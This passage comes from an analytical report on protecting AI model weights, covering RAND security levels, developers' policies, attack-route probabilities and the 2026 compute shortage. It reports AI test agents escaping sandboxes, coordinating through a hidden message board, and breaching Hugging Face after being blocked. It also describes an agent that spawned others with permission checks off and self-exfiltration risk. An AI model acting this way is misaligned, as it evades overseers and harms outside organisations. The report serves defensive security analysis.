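A developer can reach SL3 largely by giving fewer people and programs access to the weights and monitoring that access more closely. At SL4 it also has to stop trusting much of its equipment. State hackers may know many zero-days, flaws that the software's maker has not yet discovered or fixed, so RAND's researchers want the most important protections built into hardware, which may require changes to how data centres are set up. The SL4 benchmark also includes confidential computing, which helps protect the weights while they are in use, when encryption alone does not. Experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important, but the researchers judged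 in mid-2024 that it was not yet ready for everyday use.

The growing number of layers also guards against unknown flaws. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each layer, and the layers fail independently, the chance of getting through all of them is one in 100 with two layers, one in 10,000 with four and one in 100 million with eight. Real layers often share software, suppliers and administrators, so they rarely fail independently and the true chances are higher.

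The SL5 benchmark exempts weights in production use from complete network isolation, because isolated weights cannot serve the public. The researchers concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. The draft SL5 standard of 2026 is an attempt to work out what SL5 would involve.

### How much the levels can tell us

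The levels rest on preliminary estimates by experts, not on tests in which hackers tried to break into systems built to each benchmark. The researchers asked the experts to score how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 for low to 5 for high, and took what they call a conceptual "center of mass" of the answers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The researchers then usually put a measure against a particular vector in the benchmark for the weakest class of attacker that scored above 1 for that vector.

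Each score describes one operation against an average technology company with basic security. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If each operation independently has a 10 per cent chance of success, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of 20 will succeed.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Calling a company "at SL3" therefore has a fairly clear meaning, but the meaning of "at SL4" depends a good deal on who is judging. RAND's researchers say the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

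The scores could also be too low for capable attackers. Many of the national security experts told the researchers that most of the major state attacks they know about never become public. Eight of the 38 vectors were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for one or both of the state classes, so a company that has mostly dealt with criminals may never have prepared for them.

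The scores date from 2024, and AI models have become much better at hacking since then. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and other models with internet access and without their normal safeguards. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the report, the models acted against real targets in ten of 122 runs of one challenge. The most serious case was an attempted supply chain attack. The test suggests that techniques RAND's experts associated with skilled groups are becoming available to less skilled ones, though it does not show that a model could steal weights from a well-defended developer.

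### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August 2026. According to rud.is, the company says in an appendix on weight security that its protections are designed to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who combine several unknown flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.

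This admission is good evidence about Anthropic, because the company gains little by understating its security. It is weaker evidence about competitors, because Anthropic presumably cannot inspect their internal systems.

Anthropic calls these protections ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3, which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. ASL-3 appears to be the weaker standard on insiders, because it covers only the less sophisticated ones while SL3 has no such limit. If the exclusion of sophisticated insiders extends to administrators at a cloud provider, it could matter a great deal for a developer that rents its machines.

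The report lists ten controls:

- limits on outgoing bandwidth
- approval by two people for access to the weights
- a rule that computers run only approved programs
- hardware security keys
- checks on which devices may connect
- restrictions on where cloud storage may be
- hourly renewal of login for privileged cloud accounts
- separation of networks
- central monitoring for unusual activity
- rejection of privileged commands from unapproved locations

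These controls come from several of RAND's levels. Hardware keys are in the SL2 benchmark, and approval by more than one person is in SL3. Limits on output speed first appear in SL4, although RAND's researchers want hardware to enforce them. Each level requires every measure below it, so a company can have some SL4 measures and still fall short of SL3. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which, so readers cannot tell how completely any one control applies.

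Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect for three reasons. It is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity. Better models are strengthening attackers faster than defenders are improving. Stricter customer checks and defences against distillation also give anyone trying to copy a model more reason to steal its weights.

According to the report, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic has released Fable 5 publicly but offers Mythos 5 only by invitation because of its hacking ability. The difference between them is the stricter filtering around Fable 5, so a thief who copied the weights from a server for the public model would also have the restricted one.

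According to the report, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform in April 2026 and obtained a key that let them use several models. These included the unreleased Mythos Preview, which was accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and says the contractors reached no weights or customer data.

In the other case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start more agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. No monitoring system covered these agents, and Anthropic discovered them only because of the deletions. It believes the agent made a mistake but has no record to confirm this. The report does not link the incident to the weights, but an intruder on that cluster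 might have gone unnoticed in the same way. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the permission bypass, but its monitoring of AI use on sensitive clusters still has gaps.

AI agents with this much access are also a kind of insider. Anthropic's report rates the risk of a model copying its own weights out of the company as low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that report, thezvi (2026) is unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from doing so. Evidence from current models cannot settle this disagreement because it is about later, more capable ones.

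### Outside review

Outsiders have examined some of Anthropic's safety work, but not how it protects its weights. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report and concluded in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. A METR employee also spent three weeks early in 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI use and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

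Both exercises turned up problems that Anthropic's own staff had missed or judged less serious. A similar review of weight security might do the same. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report.

### The Financial Times report

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not verify the report. The claim concerns how well the companies could resist an attack and is not evidence that anyone has stolen their weights.

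Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do a lot more and that the government should require it. Rosen thinks stronger security would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access, which could slow the companies' research.

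The rating is plausible for Anthropic because the company itself does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers, which puts it well short of SL4. Whether it reaches SL3 is less certain, since that depends on many measures that outsiders cannot inspect. For OpenAI, the rating relies on the two unnamed people and Rosen. It is unclear from the published accounts who carried out the underlying assessments or what evidence they saw, and all three people may have been drawing on the same work.

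Both companies replied to the newspaper, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek summary of the report. OpenAI called the security of its models a core priority and said it uses many layers of protection, including some that use AI. Anthropic accepted that it needs to invest more against advanced state threats, and described protecting the most powerful models as a matter of national security that requires government and industry to cooperate. In the replies as reported, neither company named a RAND level.

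Two days earlier, the US National Security Agency had warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although US officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. If a model can help break encryption, states have a much stronger reason to steal it, and SL3 is not meant to stop them.

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported on OpenAI's security, citing sources at the company. According to a summary by the Ukrainian site Babel, the sources said that OpenAI kept much of its technology on systems with no internet connection, required fingerprint scans for some rooms and blocked every internet connection it had not specifically approved. It also limited knowledge of new projects to small groups. Staff on the o1 model, for instance, had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. Several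 of these measures resemble parts of RAND's higher benchmarks. But the weights of a public chatbot cannot stay offline, and rules about conversation protect research methods more than they protect weights.

### What the developers have promised

Anthropic's security commitments have become less binding. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required the company to introduce stricter safeguards, including protection against theft of the weights, if a model passed a certain level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures.

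That version also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic calls this a minor revision, but insiders were among the threats that most worried RAND's experts. Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first deployed models under ASL-3.

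The third version of the policy, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Anthropic itself plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3 for these models.

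For models that could automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic again recommends roughly SL4, calibrated to the strongest plausible attackers. It also recommends insider controls that would bind even a company's chief executive. For that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search those records for threats. It said in April 2026 that the research projects had begun. It treats its more detailed targets as public goals to grade itself against rather than hard commitments.

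Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses to improve its security while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses influence. The argument has some force, because a dangerous model stolen from one developer can do harm however well the others guard theirs. But it also gives every developer a reason to wait for the others to act first.

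Another reason Anthropic gave, according to an unofficial summary of its announcement, was RAND's finding that robust protection against states is "currently not possible". RAND was referring to SL5. It expected SL4 to be expensive and disruptive, but did not call it impossible. The finding is therefore a good reason not to promise SL5, but it does much less to explain why Anthropic will not commit to SL4, the level it recommends to everyone.

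Developers revise these policies often. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions between February and July 2026, so comparisons hold only for particular dates. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses RAND's scale. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Google DeepMind, too, presents these levels as recommendations for the whole field and says its own adoption may depend on what other developers do.

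OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires sufficient safeguards before the release of any model that the company rates High in capability. If the company rates a model Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised less in its risk management framework of August 2025. It claimed security sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models, which leaves out hackers who work for a government. Anthropic's ASL-3 leaves out the most capable of them too, but Anthropic has at least published the higher level of security that it thinks the industry needs.

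## How the weakest component sets the level of protection

Brackett's second claim, in her brief for the Atlantic Council, is that valuable AI files are "only as secure as the weakest component of their infrastructure". This is too strong if taken literally. A developer's recruitment website may be its weakest system, but taking it over gets a thief no closer to the model weights unless the website leads to something that holds them.

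Comparing routes is more accurate than comparing components. A route is everything an attacker has to get through to reach a copy of the file, and it may cross equipment from several companies. The file is at most as secure as the easiest route to it, and it can be less secure because an attacker who fails on one route may succeed on another.

### Routes and barriers

Suppose an attacker can try n routes, and the chances of success on them are p1, p2 and so on up to pn. If the routes are independent, meaning that the result on one does not change the odds on another, the attacker fails on all of them with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pn). The chance of theft is therefore:

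1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pn)

In a hypothetical example, a developer has four well-defended routes, each giving an attacker a 1 per cent chance of success, and one weak route giving a 20 per cent chance. Extra effort can reduce the risk much more on the weak route than on any of the others.

| What the developer does | Each strong route | Weak route | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 20% | 23.2% |
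| Halves the risk on all four strong routes | 0.5% | 20% | 21.6% |
| Halves the risk on the weak route | 1% | 10% | 13.5% |
| Adds a second barrier to the weak route that stops nine in ten attempts | 1% | 2% | 5.9% |

Improving the four strong routes lowers the risk by less than two percentage points, while the same proportional improvement to the weak route lowers it by almost ten. Adding a second barrier to the weak route lowers the risk even more. An attacker must then get past both barriers, as with RAND's layers of security, and the chance of doing so is 20 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2 per cent. After this change, the four strong routes account for most of the remaining risk, so the developer should look at them next.

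The formula assumes that the attacker tries every route. An attacker who can try only once, perhaps because a failed attempt would alert the developer, picks the route most likely to succeed. In the example, that attacker succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and halving the risk on the four strong routes does not change that.

Attackers also care about cost. Suppose bribing an administrator works 30 per cent of the time and costs $3 million, while an attack through a supplier's outdated server works 20 per cent of the time and costs $100,000. On average, each success costs $10 million through bribery and $500,000 through the server. Most attackers would choose the server, so a developer that spent its whole budget on vetting administrators would not slow them down.

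Brackett's wording fits less well when there are many similar routes. If each of 100 routes has a 0.5 per cent chance of theft, the overall chance of theft is 39 per cent, and strengthening any one route hardly helps. Cutting the number of routes to 20 reduces the overall chance to 9.5 per cent. RAND's SL3 benchmark works partly by reducing the number of routes, through a central store for the weights and limits on who can reach them.

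Detection can act as another barrier at every step of a route. If a theft takes ten steps, and at each step there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody notices and removes the attacker, only about 11 per cent of attempts succeed. Detection stops a theft only if somebody acts on the alarm.

### When failures are linked

The 5.9 per cent in the table holds only if the two barriers on the weak route fail independently. If both run the same software, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the attacker knows a flaw that opens both, the chance of getting through that route rises from 2 to 6.9 per cent, and the overall chance of theft rises from 5.9 to 10.6 per cent. The second barrier is still worth having, but the developer would overrate it by treating it as independent.

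Shared software can make theft from a single developer less likely when several routes of attack depend on it. Five independent routes, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, give an attacker a 67 per cent chance of getting in somewhere. If all five depend on one program, so that they fail together or not at all, the chance is only 20 per cent. However, one flaw in a shared program may expose many organisations at the same time, and a customer cannot escape it by changing provider. Brackett cites research showing that independently built cloud services can contain similar flaws because they use the same open-source code or similar designs. A flaw found in NVIDIA's container software in 2025 affected customers regardless of which cloud they used.

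Stolen credentials also undermine the calculation by creating routes that nobody had listed. Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of breaking into a developer's helpdesk. The helpdesk has no connection to the weights, so a list of routes would leave it out. But if one in four such break-ins reveals the password of an administrator who can copy the weights, the helpdesk adds a route with a 7.5 per cent chance of success. That is more than the four strong routes in the earlier example combined. A developer therefore has to consider what each system could reveal as well as what it connects to.

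### A model held by several providers

Every copy of a model's weights is the same, so a thief needs only one. Suppose a developer runs a model at three cloud providers, and the yearly chance of theft is 2 per cent at two of them and 10 per cent at the third. If the risks are independent, the overall chance of theft is 13.6 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for a developer that uses only one of the better providers. Improving security at the two better providers cannot bring the overall chance below 10 per cent, because the risk at the third remains.

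An extra provider makes the service more reliable but also makes the weights easier to steal. A service that can run at any of the three providers stops only when all three are down. If each is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, all three are down together one millionth of the time. Developers have other good reasons to use several providers, including the shortage of chips.

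Each new provider also has subcontractors and internal processes that a customer needs to check, as Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) warn in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*. A developer could limit the damage from a breach by keeping an unreleased model at the provider it trusts most and letting the others serve older models, whose weights are worth less to a thief.

### Who pays to fix the weakest link

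A developer can't control how much its suppliers spend on securing their systems. The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed this kind of problem in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), using an imaginary island. Each resident owns a wedge of land and builds the dike along that land's stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods everyone, so the height of that dike determines the whole island's protection.

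When people's contributions to a shared good add up, each person is tempted to give little and rely on the others. Hirshleifer showed that this problem tends to be considerably less severe in the weakest-link case. A resident with a low dike cannot rely on a neighbour's high one, because the water will come over the low dike. Building higher than everyone else also adds no protection, so each resident has a reason to match the rest.

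A developer that keeps its weights with a cloud provider is worse off than the islanders. A flood ruins every islander's land, but if somebody copies the weights, the provider loses much less than the developer. The developer also cannot see most of what the provider does, whereas the islanders can see one another's dikes.

In Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), each party weighs what it would gain from a more reliable system against the cost of its own effort. In the weakest-link case, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of effort for everyone, since the others would waste any effort beyond that. Adding parties tends to make the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with little to gain.

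Suppose a control at a cloud provider costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. A developer with $500 million at stake would avoid an average of $5 million a year in losses. The provider, which would lose a $50 million contract after a theft, would avoid only $500,000, so it has no reason to buy the control. The developer could pay for it and still be $3 million a year better off. But the developer would need to confirm that the control was installed and kept running, because the provider, once paid, has little reason to install or maintain it.

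Even a single company may sensibly leave a weak point alone for a while. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore, 2010) models a defender who is unsure which part of the system is weakest. The attacker finds that part and strikes, the defender repairs it, and the attacker moves to the next-weakest part. The attacks cause losses, but the defender learns from them where to spend. Waiting can be rational if the defender is very unsure where attacks will come from and can strengthen its defences later without much extra cost.

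In a simple version of their argument, a defender suspects five weak points, each of which would cost $1 million to fix, but only one is really weak. Fixing all five costs $5 million. If the defender waits for an attack to reveal which one it is, and the attack causes $2 million of damage, the total is $3 million including the repair. A shop that loses money to card fraud might reasonably choose to wait.

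The argument does not carry over well to model weights. A thief needs to succeed only once, and the developer cannot get the secret back by fixing the flaw afterwards. If the weights cost $300 million to replace, even a 5 per cent chance of losing them is an expected loss of $15 million, three times the cost of fixing all five weak points. The developer also learns nothing from waiting if it fails to notice the theft. Waiting makes more sense for systems where early attacks do limited damage and leave clear traces.

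### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that can operate a computer and work through a long task by itself. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability with a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym, and had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents began looking online for the answers to the tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. The agents were looking for test answers rather than weights, but the case shows in detail how attackers move through weak secondary systems.

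OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. When one agent tried to connect to the internet on 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. But the sandboxes could also reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to get out of the sandboxes.

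Outside, the agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login, and used it as a base. Modal says the agents did not compromise its platform. They also found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, then attacked the system that processes datasets people upload to Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary of its investigation, which traces the break-in to two flaws in that system.

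A dataset processor is an obvious place for a break-in because it opens files from strangers. The damage would have been much smaller if the machines running it had not given access to other systems. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's full report by the Italian firm noze, identifies several ordinary mistakes that let the agents go further. Nanos and colleagues add that Hugging Face had no rule on the affected cluster to refuse programs that asked for excessive privileges. The table combines these failures with the earlier ones.

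| Where | Missing or inadequate control | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service | Isolation from the internet | Agents with no internet access of their own got out through the service |
| OpenAI's sandboxes | Separate credentials for separate jobs | In June, agents used a shared credential to gain administrator rights over the package service |
| Application on Modal | A login | Agents gained a base outside OpenAI's network |
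| Hugging Face's dataset processor | Safe handling of uploaded files | Agents ran their own commands on 41 processing workers |
| Hugging Face's clusters | Refusal of overprivileged programs | Agents could start programs with control over the underlying servers |
| Hugging Face's shared account | Limited permissions | One stolen credential gave administrator access, because of a setup error |
| Hugging Face's stored keys | Separation from exposed machines | Agents could create valid identities and join the company's private network |

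OpenAI says that the agents went from one worker to administrator or host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The accounts differ slightly on what the agents obtained. OpenAI reports administrator-level access to one connected cluster and the creation of a highly privileged program in another, while noze describes administrator access across several internal clusters.

The agents used the unknown flaws to get in and stolen credentials for most of the steps after that. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary from a security training organisation, reaches the same conclusion and recommends minimal permissions and short-lived credentials. Both are long-established measures that also work against human attackers.

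Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test. OpenAI reports that the agents also downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's code. The losses were small for such a deep intrusion, probably because the agents were searching for test answers and ignored most of what else they could reach. A thief looking for unreleased models might have taken far more with the same access.

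The breach supports the route version of Brackett's claim better than her own wording, because no single component exposed Hugging Face. The agents needed a way out of OpenAI's sandbox, a way into the dataset processor and credentials that worked elsewhere. An effective barrier at any of these points might have stopped or at least delayed them. Several of the weak points also belonged to organisations that Hugging Face did not control.

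### How long detection took

The agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face worker early on Saturday 11 July. The last action that investigators recovered took place about 58 hours later, on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut network access. Several monitoring systems had raised alerts, according to noze, but Hugging Face did not rate them as serious enough or connect them during the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company has changed its alerting so that a serious signal now reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

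OpenAI took longer. The agents got onto the internet on 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to discover what they had done came 11 days later, on 19 July. That alert was about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It linked the agents to the breach on 20 July, after it found Hugging Face credentials among their files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

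Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. In May, agents in separate sandboxes began leaving one another notes in the package service. By 26 May some had reached the internet through the same service, and an internal team noticed both behaviours around that time. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

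On 4 July the agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI's security team then found that the agents had gained administrator rights over it. The team blocked the flaw the agents had used, withdrew the shared credential and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the people leading this response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

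The agents got out again about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, through a different weakness in it. Böhme and Moore describe this cycle, in which the defender repairs one weak point and the attacker finds the next. OpenAI used what it learned from the first intrusion to repair the service, but left the sandboxes able to reach it. After 20 July it removed the package service from these sandboxes.

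OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which checks the agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be right, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident closely. The alert of 27 June is another reason for caution, because the monitoring worked and the test continued anyway. OpenAI has since also changed its procedure, and now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

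Outsiders have checked only part of the story. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR. Greenblatt (2026), who works at Redwood Research, summarises the finding that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI chose those dates, which leave out the warnings of May and June. The investigation also examined the agents' behaviour, not either company's security. Most of what is known about the missing controls therefore comes from the companies themselves. Their accounts agree on the main sequence of events, though, and neither company had much to gain from inventing embarrassing mistakes.

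### Many attempts and independent layers

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took over four and a half days, including preparations outside its systems. Willison (2026) quotes the company's main lesson, which is that attackers working at machine speed make ordinary weaknesses more harmful to defenders, because they can test more paths and replace failed ones faster. This follows from the formula for routes, in which each new path raises the chance that at least one succeeds. A method that has failed once will usually fail again, but the agents kept trying new ones and sharing what they found.

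Defenders also cannot count on such an attacker to give up when the reward isn't worth the effort. OpenAI says that most of the agents already had the correct answers to their tasks but kept going because they believed the scoring program would also check how they got those answers. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so days of hacking did not raise their scores.

OpenAI's main remedy is layered defence, with several overlapping controls for each purpose. High-risk code now has to run inside a virtual machine with two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. Nanos and colleagues apply a similar test to GPU clouds, calling a design bad if a single mistake can immediately expose one customer's data to another.

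The number of layers matters less than whether one failure can remove several of them. Two firewalls count as one layer if the same administrator account can switch both off. On 19 July, the agents obtained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI now uses additional controls to stop sandboxes and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. A developer that rents its machines faces the same problem with its cloud provider. If the provider's control plane manages the sandbox, the firewall and the logs, an intruder who takes over the control plane may be able to defeat all three. To add an independent layer, the developer would need a control that the provider's administrators cannot change, such as encryption with keys that only the developer holds. Protecting weights this way while they are in use requires confidential computing.

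## How scarce compute changes decisions about security

Brackett's third claim is that the shortage of AI compute may lead organisations to put quick access to it ahead of security. There is good evidence of a shortage for most of 2026, although supply had begun to ease by November. Its effect on what buyers and providers do about security is much harder to establish, because most contracts between AI developers and cloud companies are private.

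### The shortage of 2026

GPUs normally get cheaper to rent as they age. McKinsey puts the list price of Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for training, at $3.00 an hour in 2023 and $2.00 in 2025. Prices then began to rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. *Neoclouds*, a blog post by measuredai, puts the price at about $2.65 by May.

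These prices understate the shortage, because in the spring many customers could not rent GPUs at any price. The price table in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand GPUs, rented by the hour without a long contract, as sold out from February to April 2026. When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or similar chips, half the providers it asked had none. Customers who wanted Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips had to wait until June or July, and buyers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Contrary Research, which studies companies for investors, repeats brokers' estimate that demand exceeded supply by 50 to one, but calls it anecdotal.

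SemiAnalysis helps AI developers find GPUs and sells price data, so it benefits from interest in the market. But its account of rising prices matches what the cloud companies reported later in the year.

A shortage of memory chips made matters worse. SemiAnalysis estimates that contract prices for two common types of memory rose to about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their own prices by more than the memory had cost them, and some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. Buyers therefore had fewer GPUs to rent, even where the GPUs themselves were available.

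Electricity is another constraint. According to measuredai, most companies that own buildings with a working power supply and grid connection are former bitcoin miners, and neoclouds rent space from them because such sites are scarce. McKinsey expects AI to need about 200 gigawatts by 2030 and considers the supply of infrastructure the main bottleneck. Delays also affect Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, which now expects some of the capacity supplied by other companies in the first half of 2027 instead of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nebius CEO Arkady Volozh Eyes Pre-Tax Breakeven By 2027-End*.

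Prices kept rising until the autumn. In late October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published figures from Ornn, a company that tracks GPU prices. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases since January of 160 per cent for the H200, 120 per cent for the B200 (a Blackwell chip) and 35 per cent for the H100. A Russian summary, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 143, 111 and 54 per cent. These figures may mix up two comparisons, because Asianet Newsable gives a range of 9 to 143 per cent for the gap between actual prices and those expected if the chips had lost value steadily over six years. Both versions show steep increases for the newer chips.

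The price also depends on how you measure it. In mid-October an index of actual H100 rentals at neoclouds was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

### Where supply has eased

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" at the end of November. According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese summary of that article, an executive at a company that runs AI models said multi-year rents for some of the most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40 per cent in a few weeks. The head of another such company had just agreed three- to five-year contracts at up to 20 per cent below October's average. At an event for trading GPU contracts, 59 per cent of participants wanted to sell and 23 per cent to buy.

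SpaceX, which rents out GPUs through its AI business, also cut its prices. *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (Sen) cites a SemiAnalysis report that smaller customers now pay $10 to $12 an hour for Blackwell chips, down from $15 or more.

But the market has not collapsed. Ornn's price for an on-demand B200 fell by 8.8 per cent between 8 and 24 November but remained about twice its January level. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the B200 had recovered to $9.52 an hour by 28 November, while the more expensive B300 had fallen to $10.85. Three companies that publish price indexes told TechCrunch in early December that rents were fairly stable, according to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*. The article adds that the problem may be distribution, with some companies holding GPUs they don't need while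 others still want more. Most of the index data come from neoclouds, so they are a weaker guide to prices at the hyperscale clouds.

### Renting from whoever has capacity

McKinsey says that in this market "any credible provider with a rack online" can expect to find buyers. If so, a provider loses few sales by leaving weaknesses in its security.

AI developers will rent computing capacity even from a competitor. In May 2026, in its largest known rental deal, Anthropic agreed to rent capacity from xAI, the part of SpaceX that develops the rival chatbot Grok. According to Sen, Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Google also rents from SpaceX, for about $920 million a month, although it designs its own AI chips and runs one of the largest clouds.

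A competitor that operates the machines has more reason than most compute providers to want to know what runs on them. Anthropic evidently decided that the capacity was worth this risk. It may still have kept its usual security requirements, or insisted on stricter ones because of the rivalry. The published accounts cover the price and length of the deal but not who has access to the machines.

Chinese developers face a more severe shortage because US export controls bar the best chips from China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* puts this year's supply of Chinese-designed chips at up to 3.5 million and demand at well over 5 million. Many developers therefore rent abroad, but Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners that at least 51 per cent of their services must go to non-Chinese companies. Moonshot has discussed renting clusters of 8,000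 or more Blackwell chips in Europe. According to one source, under the proposal it would pay 30 to 50 per cent more in advance than a non-Chinese customer.

A company in Moonshot's position has few sellers of compute to choose from, so it probably cannot be demanding about security. This is an inference, because the reports do not describe what Moonshot asked the providers about protecting its models. Its choice of sellers is limited partly for political reasons, so easier supply elsewhere may not help it much.

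### What buyers can still demand

Before late 2025, neoclouds had spare GPUs and competed for customers. SemiAnalysis says providers could later ask for higher prices, longer contracts and larger upfront payments, and choose start dates that suited them.

Nebius, for example, raised its hourly rates for four types of GPU by 17 to 21 per cent in October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). More than 90 per cent of the contract value it signed in the third quarter included payment in advance (Zacks, *NBIS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates on AI Cloud Growth, Asset-Light Gains*). These payments more than covered the capital spending for those contracts, including data centre construction and networking (CNA, *Nebius beats quarterly revenue estimates on strong AI demand*). In the previous quarter they had covered 50 to 60 per cent.

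Paying in advance can weaken a customer's bargaining position. If a provider promises a security control and does not install it, a customer who pays monthly can threaten to withhold the next payment. A customer who has already paid for the equipment may have to go to court or hope that the provider cares about its reputation.

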